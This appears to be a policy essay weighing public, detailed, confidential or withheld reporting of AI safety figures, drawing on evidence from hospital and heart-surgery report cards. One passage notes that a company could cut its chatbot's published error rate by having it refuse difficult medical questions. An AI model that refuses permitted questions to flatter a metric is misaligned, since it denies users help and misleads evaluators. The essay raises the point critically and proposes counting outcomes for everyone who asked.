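An evaluator's freedom to publish matters only if publication changes something for the better. The argument that it does has five premises. First, outsiders lack information that they need and the measured party has. Second, a simple figure reaches them where a hundred-page report wouldn't. Third, they act on the figure. Fourth, the measured party responds to what they do, or to what it fears they will do. Fifth, the response improves real quality and not just the figure.

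Most of the useful evidence comes from health care, where researchers have compared places that published results with places that didn't.

### Whether outsiders need the figure

Patients can't judge a heart surgeon's skill before an operation, and a published death rate gives them useful information. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarises a study by Jha and others of New York's surgery reports. Patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report had a risk-adjusted death rate of 1.59%, compared with 2.78% for those who picked from the bottom quarter. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's warning about individual ranks still holds, since a group of highly ranked surgeons can be better on average even when nobody can tell which of two neighbours in the table is better.

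But the need for information can sometimes be met without publishing it. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues point out in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that many American insurers and groups of large employers use such data to choose doctors and hospitals on people's behalf. A hospital buying AI software could likewise ask its own experts to read the full test results, but someone using a free chatbot at home has no such expert.

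### The Wisconsin experiment

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care together, published a report comparing 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. The report listed the best performers first, highlighted them in colour and marked each result as better than expected, as expected or worse. The Alliance put the report in the local newspaper, and some employers mailed it to their staff.

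*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) used the report to compare public and private reporting. The study randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report, and after nine months asked managers what their hospitals were doing to improve. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then examined results over two years. Obstetrics gave the clearest comparison because it had the most low scores.

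| Obstetric result | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

The managers who received private reports knew just as much about their own low scores, but far fewer of them acted on the bleeding problem. Luck can't easily explain the difference in outcomes either, since low scorers in all three groups should have had some bad luck that didn't recur.

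Patients hardly used the report to choose a hospital. In a survey two years later, 14% of local people had come across it. Only 10% of those had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, though almost half had talked about it. Hibbard and colleagues also examined 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after it, and found no shift towards the better hospitals.

The hospitals therefore responded without losing market share, although the usual case for publishing a figure assumes that outsiders will act on it. Their managers had expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share, and they were right. Shortly after publication, 63% of people who had come across the report could name a lower-rated hospital, compared with 40% of those surveyed beforehand. Fear for its reputation may be enough to make an organisation respond, even if no customers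 leave. Customers might matter more where switching is easier. Over 85% of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital or its partners, so patients who changed hospital would usually have had to change doctor too.

The experiment has a serious weakness because the researchers didn't randomly choose the 24 hospitals in the public report. All 24 were in an area where employers had already been pressing for better care, so those hospitals might have worked harder without any publicity.

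The advantage of public over private reporting also disappeared in a second analysis, which took more account of hospitals' size and of differences in how much their scores varied. Public and private reports both did better than no report, by about the same amount. The public group's advantage returned when Hibbard and colleagues left out one large regional hospital whose score had worsened. Excluding a hospital after seeing its result is a weak basis for a conclusion, and it ignores the patients of a large hospital. The study is good evidence that publicity prompts managers to act, but much weaker evidence that it helps patients more than a confidential report does.

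### New York's death rates for heart surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who accept the sickest patients, so New York adjusts for risk. A statistical model uses each patient's age, other illnesses and similar facts to predict the chance of death. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives the calculation that follows:

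risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

The expected rate is the average of the patients' predicted chances of dying. If the statewide rate is 2.5%, a surgeon who loses 3% of patients when the model predicts 4% gets an adjusted rate of 1.9%. A colleague who loses only 2% when the model predicts 1% gets a worse adjusted rate, 5%. New York's 2014–2016 data counted deaths from any cause within 30 days or before the patient left hospital, whichever was longer, according to *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*. A hospital therefore couldn't improve its figure by discharging a dying patient.

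Death rates fell quickly after reporting began. In studies collected by Campanella and colleagues, the statewide risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%. The group with the worst rate in 1989 went from 7.12% to 2.77% by 1992, although part of such an improvement is usually due to the group having had bad luck in the first year.

Heart surgery was becoming safer nationwide, so publication can't account for all of the 41%. Among Medicare patients, the unadjusted death rate fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally between 1987 and 1992. If New York had only matched the national trend, its 1992 rate would have been 81% of its 1987 rate. The actual figure was 67%, which is about 17% lower.

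Supporters credit the reports for this difference, but sceptics suspect that surgeons became more selective. In one survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Risk adjustment should remove the incentive to turn away sicker patients, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that aren't in the model.

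A made-up example shows how selection could lower the published rate while more people die. Of 1,000 patients who need surgery, 800 are fairly healthy and have a 1% risk of dying from the operation. The other 200 are sicker, with a 10% risk of dying if they have surgery and 15% if they don't. When surgeons operate on everyone, 28 patients die, a rate of 2.8%. If the surgeons turn away 100 of the sicker patients, 18 of the 900 they operate on die, so the published rate falls to 2%. But another 15 die without surgery, which brings total deaths to 33.

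To find out whether this was happening, Dranove and colleagues followed elderly Medicare patients who had suffered a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on, but they have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The data covered about 1.8 million patients from 1987 to 1994. The study compared the change in the two states that published with the change elsewhere:

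effect = (after − before in New York and Pennsylvania) − (after − before in other states)

The rate of bypass surgery within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, entirely among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, received fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment in which doctors widen an artery with a balloon. They had more repeat heart attacks, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 points from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the increase in the other wasn't statistically significant.

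When the same researchers looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had, deaths appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The same records showed either harm or an apparent benefit, depending on which patients were included.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had made patients worse off, at least in the short run. The one clear benefit was that teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the sicker heart attack patients. The evidence of complications is fairly strong and held up when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Only two states published reports, so something else that changed there in the early 1990s could also have affected the results.

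The study covers only the first four years of reporting, and it warns against concluding that report cards are harmful in general. In the long run, poor surgeons might leave the field and others might improve. The study also suggests reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, which would make it harder to benefit from turning patients away.

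AI developers can select their cases too. If a publisher counts dangerous errors per medical answer, a company can lower its rate by making its chatbot refuse difficult questions. The publisher could prevent this by counting what happened to everyone who asked.

### What the systematic reviews found

Fung, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Review*, reviewed 45 articles on whether publishing performance data improves health care. They concluded that publication stimulates improvement work in hospitals, but that its effect on care itself remained uncertain. According to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series that condenses reviews for policymakers, 9 of 11 hospital studies in the review found that publication led to improvement work, and 7 of 11 found better clinical outcomes. Only 3 of 9 found that hospitals with better results gained market share. All but two of the 45 studies came from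 the United States, and only two were randomised trials.

Later reviews are more favourable, but they disagree about how strong the evidence is. Campanella and colleagues combined ten studies and found a 15% lower risk of death with public reporting (95% interval 8% to 21%), although results varied greatly between studies. Fourteen of the 27 studies in the wider review compared the same hospitals before and after publication, so some of the improvement they attribute to reporting may have come from advances that medicine was making anyway.

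Cochrane's *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare consumers and providers* (2018) used stricter criteria and accepted only 12 studies. It found low-certainty evidence that publication makes little or no difference to patients' choices or providers' performance, though it may slightly improve some patient outcomes. None of the 12 studies provided evidence about adverse effects, so the review doesn't show that publication is safe.

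Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, reviewed 45 studies and reported moderate evidence of benefits for patient choice, improvement work and clinical outcomes. They called evidence "moderate" when more than half of the studies found a significant benefit, which gives a small effect the same weight as a large one. The reviews contain much stronger evidence that organisations respond to public reporting than that their response helps patients.

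### The return of NHS league tables

England brought back league tables for NHS trusts in September 2025, two decades after the star ratings. NHS England publishes separate tables for hospital trusts, ambulance services, and mental health and community trusts, and updates them every quarter. The measures scored include waiting times, quality of care and finances. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, argued that patients and taxpayers should know how their local services compare. The government also promised more freedom to the best trusts and more support to struggling ones.

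The King's Fund, a health think tank, objected that the public can't judge how good a hospital is from a single ranking. For example, the financial rule keeps a trust in deficit out of the top two of the four main bands, however good its care, so a patient could mistake a budget problem for a medical one. Specialist hospitals such as Moorfields Eye Hospital, which came first, also do very different work from a general hospital with a busy emergency department.

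The tables will be hard to evaluate. A trust that climbs the tables may have improved, had better luck or concentrated on whatever earns points. Every English trust is in the tables, so there is no comparison group like Wisconsin's hospitals without a report. Researchers could compare England with Wales and Scotland, as they did for the ambulance targets, but the three health services also differ in other ways.

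### Four policies for AI figures

People who accept all this evidence can still favour different policies. The choice is harder for AI because developers hold most of the evidence, the worst harms may be rare and severe, and a measure can become outdated within months.

The Wisconsin results are the best argument for simple public grades. Hibbard and colleagues think a public report needs wide distribution, an expectation that another will follow, and a design that makes the best and worst performers obvious at once. A half-yearly AI Safety Index nearly meets these conditions. AI companies also have reasons to protect their reputations, since they compete for researchers, investors and customers. An outsider can grade a company's public conduct even if the company refuses to cooperate.

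AI safety is hard to grade by outcomes. New York could count deaths because a few of every hundred patients died, but AI disasters would be much rarer. Suppose one AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the first has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the second a 95% chance, so their records will probably look identical despite the tenfold difference in risk. Safety grades therefore have to be based on tests and documented practices, which are easier to manipulate than death counts. *Police league tables and the reality of their impact* describes officers searching through reported robberies for any way to reclassify them as lesser offences. Its author, Hobday, is a serving police inspector giving his opinion, but the practice resembles what auditors found at English ambulance trusts.

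Others would publish detailed profiles without ranks. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know how it responds to distressed teenagers, while a bank needs to know whether it leaks account details, and a single overall grade can't show both. Goddard and Smith call performance indicators "can-openers", meaning that they should prompt people to investigate rather than settle the matter. A profile also suits measures that go out of date quickly, because the publisher can drop an outdated test without changing the rest.

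In 2003, the professional society for British heart surgeons listed every consultant and stated whether each met its standard, but gave no exact death rates, according to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*. The standard was lenient, since it accepted anyone within a 99.99% confidence interval of the national average. The Guardian then used the Freedom of Information Act to request figures for individual surgeons and published them, though some were not risk-adjusted. As with Ofsted's report cards, a publisher that leaves out a headline figure can't stop others from supplying one. Detailed profiles may also put less pressure on poor performers. Hibbard and colleagues suspect that most public reports fail to threaten reputations because they are too hard to interpret.

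The evidence for confidential reporting to a regulator or evaluator is better than its critics often admit. Ontario gave hospitals confidential reports on bypass surgery from 1994 to 1998 and published results from 1999. In a study listed by Campanella and colleagues, the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 29% between the years without reports and the confidential period, and didn't fall further after publication. Hospitals may already have made the easiest improvements by then, but the result shows that large gains can come before publication. In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) suggest that keeping league tables internal could reduce some of their side effects, and they recommend prominent "health warnings" where results are public.

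For AI, a regulator could see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as the details of a biological weapons test. It could also compare companies that would never show each other their records. But confidential reporting works only if someone acts on bad results. Hospitals in Ontario received reports on their own patients, and their doctors had professional reasons to do better, but a regulator may be short of staff or work for ministers who want AI investment. Recipients can also ignore private scores, as some Wisconsin hospitals did.

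The most cautious policy is to withhold a figure until researchers have validated it. Drug makers have to test for side effects before they sell a drug, whereas New York's reports may have harmed sick patients before anyone checked for harm. A bad measure can also be hard to withdraw once contracts and careers depend on it.

This policy suits slow-moving fields better than AI. Hibbard's team needed two years to find out whether obstetric care had improved. If a benchmark can separate the leading models for only a year, and validation takes nine months, buyers get three months of use from it. Checking also often depends on publication. Outsiders found many of the faults described earlier by examining published figures. A company could also call any embarrassing test "unvalidated". One way to reduce these problems is to publish early results as provisional and require validation only before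 a government or large buyer ties money or permission to them.

### Disagreements about facts and about trust

| Policy | Factual claim it depends on | Who has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple grades | Public pressure changes conduct as well as scores | The publisher that chooses what counts |
| Detailed profiles | Enough people will use the detail | The journalists and advisers who summarise it |
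| Confidential reports | Private knowledge is enough to prompt action | The regulator or evaluator |
| Withholding | An unvalidated figure does more harm than no figure | Whoever decides that a measure is valid |

Experiments could settle some of the factual claims. There are too few leading AI companies to assign them at random to public or private reporting, but an evaluator could randomise the measures. It might test every company on 30 safety measures, tell each company its results on 20 of them, and publish the results for 10 of those 20, chosen at random. If companies improved most on the published measures, publication would have helped more than private feedback alone. If they got worse on the 10 measures for which they received no results, they would probably have shifted effort away from unreported problems.

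Such an experiment would take at least a year, and companies might treat its measures differently from permanent ones. It also couldn't show whether the companies had become less likely to cause a rare disaster.

Better data would do less to settle disagreements about trust. Two people might agree that confidential reports helped in Ontario and still disagree about whether confidential reports to an AI regulator would help, because one expects officials to confront a powerful company and the other doesn't. Someone who distrusts the regulator will want the evidence made public even if that weakens security somewhat, while someone more suspicious of campaign groups and newspapers will worry more about a misleading grade.

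A track record can still narrow these disagreements. A regulator that receives confidential results could publish how many serious warnings it received each year, how many led a company to change or delay a model, and how long that took. If someone independent checked the counts, the public could judge, without seeing the confidential results, whether the regulator acts on warnings.
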